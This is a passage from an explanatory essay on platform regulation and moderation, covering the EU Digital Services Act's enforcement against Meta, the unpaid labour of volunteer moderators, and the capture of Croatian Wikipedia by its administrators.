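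Vague duties pose a greater risk to speech. A platform told to reduce harm to "civic discourse" may remove lawful posts to be safe. Rules against bots or unverified advertisers are less risky because officials can enforce them without judging opinions. Governments can easily combine both kinds of rule. The Chinese regulations that forbid fake likes also require services to uphold mainstream values and spread "positive energy".

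Regulation may also entrench large companies, which can afford lawyers and auditors that new rivals cannot. The EU partly addresses this by reserving its heaviest duties for platforms with at least 45 million users. But large platforms are not always wealthy. The first 17 platforms given these duties, listed in the European Commission's *Digital Services Act* (2023), included Wikipedia, which relies on donations.

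Enforcement is also slow. The Commission opened its case against Meta in April 2024 and took more than two and a half years to reach a preliminary view on scam advertisements, while most sellers of fake engagement deliver within three days. No regulator could keep up with individual posts, but a large fine can change what a company builds. The Brussels Times' *EU forces Meta to streamline challenges to Facebook and Instagram moderation* (2026) reports that Meta has agreed to make its tool for reporting illegal content available within two clicks instead of 11 to 20. Meta has four months to make this and the other promised changes, according to the European Commission's *Commission accepts Meta’s commitments under the DSA* (2026).

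### Objections to self-government

Volunteer moderation saves companies money. *Measuring the Monetary Value of Online Volunteer Work* (Li, Hecht and Chancellor, 2022) estimated that Reddit's moderators together worked at least 466 hours a day, worth $3.4 million a year. Many moderators enjoy the work, and they know their communities better than a contractor would. That is a good reason to leave decisions with them, but it doesn't justify a profitable company giving them poor tools or no say in its policies. AI adds to their unpaid work, because it takes seconds to generate a comment and much longer to decide whether it is genuine.

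Insiders can also capture the institution. A group of administrators controlled the Croatian-language Wikipedia for about a decade, blocked editors who disagreed, and slanted its history articles towards nationalism, according to a 2021 report commissioned by the Wikimedia Foundation. The formal safeguards were all in place, but the same group ran them. Ostrom's eighth principle would let a wider body step in when a local one fails. The foundation and editors from other language editions eventually helped remove the group's leaders, but only after years of complaints.

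Law can provide an outside appeal when a platform's owner will not. Under the Digital Services Act, users in the EU can take a platform's moderation decision to an independent dispute body, usually at little or no cost. The platform must take part in good faith, but it can reject the result.
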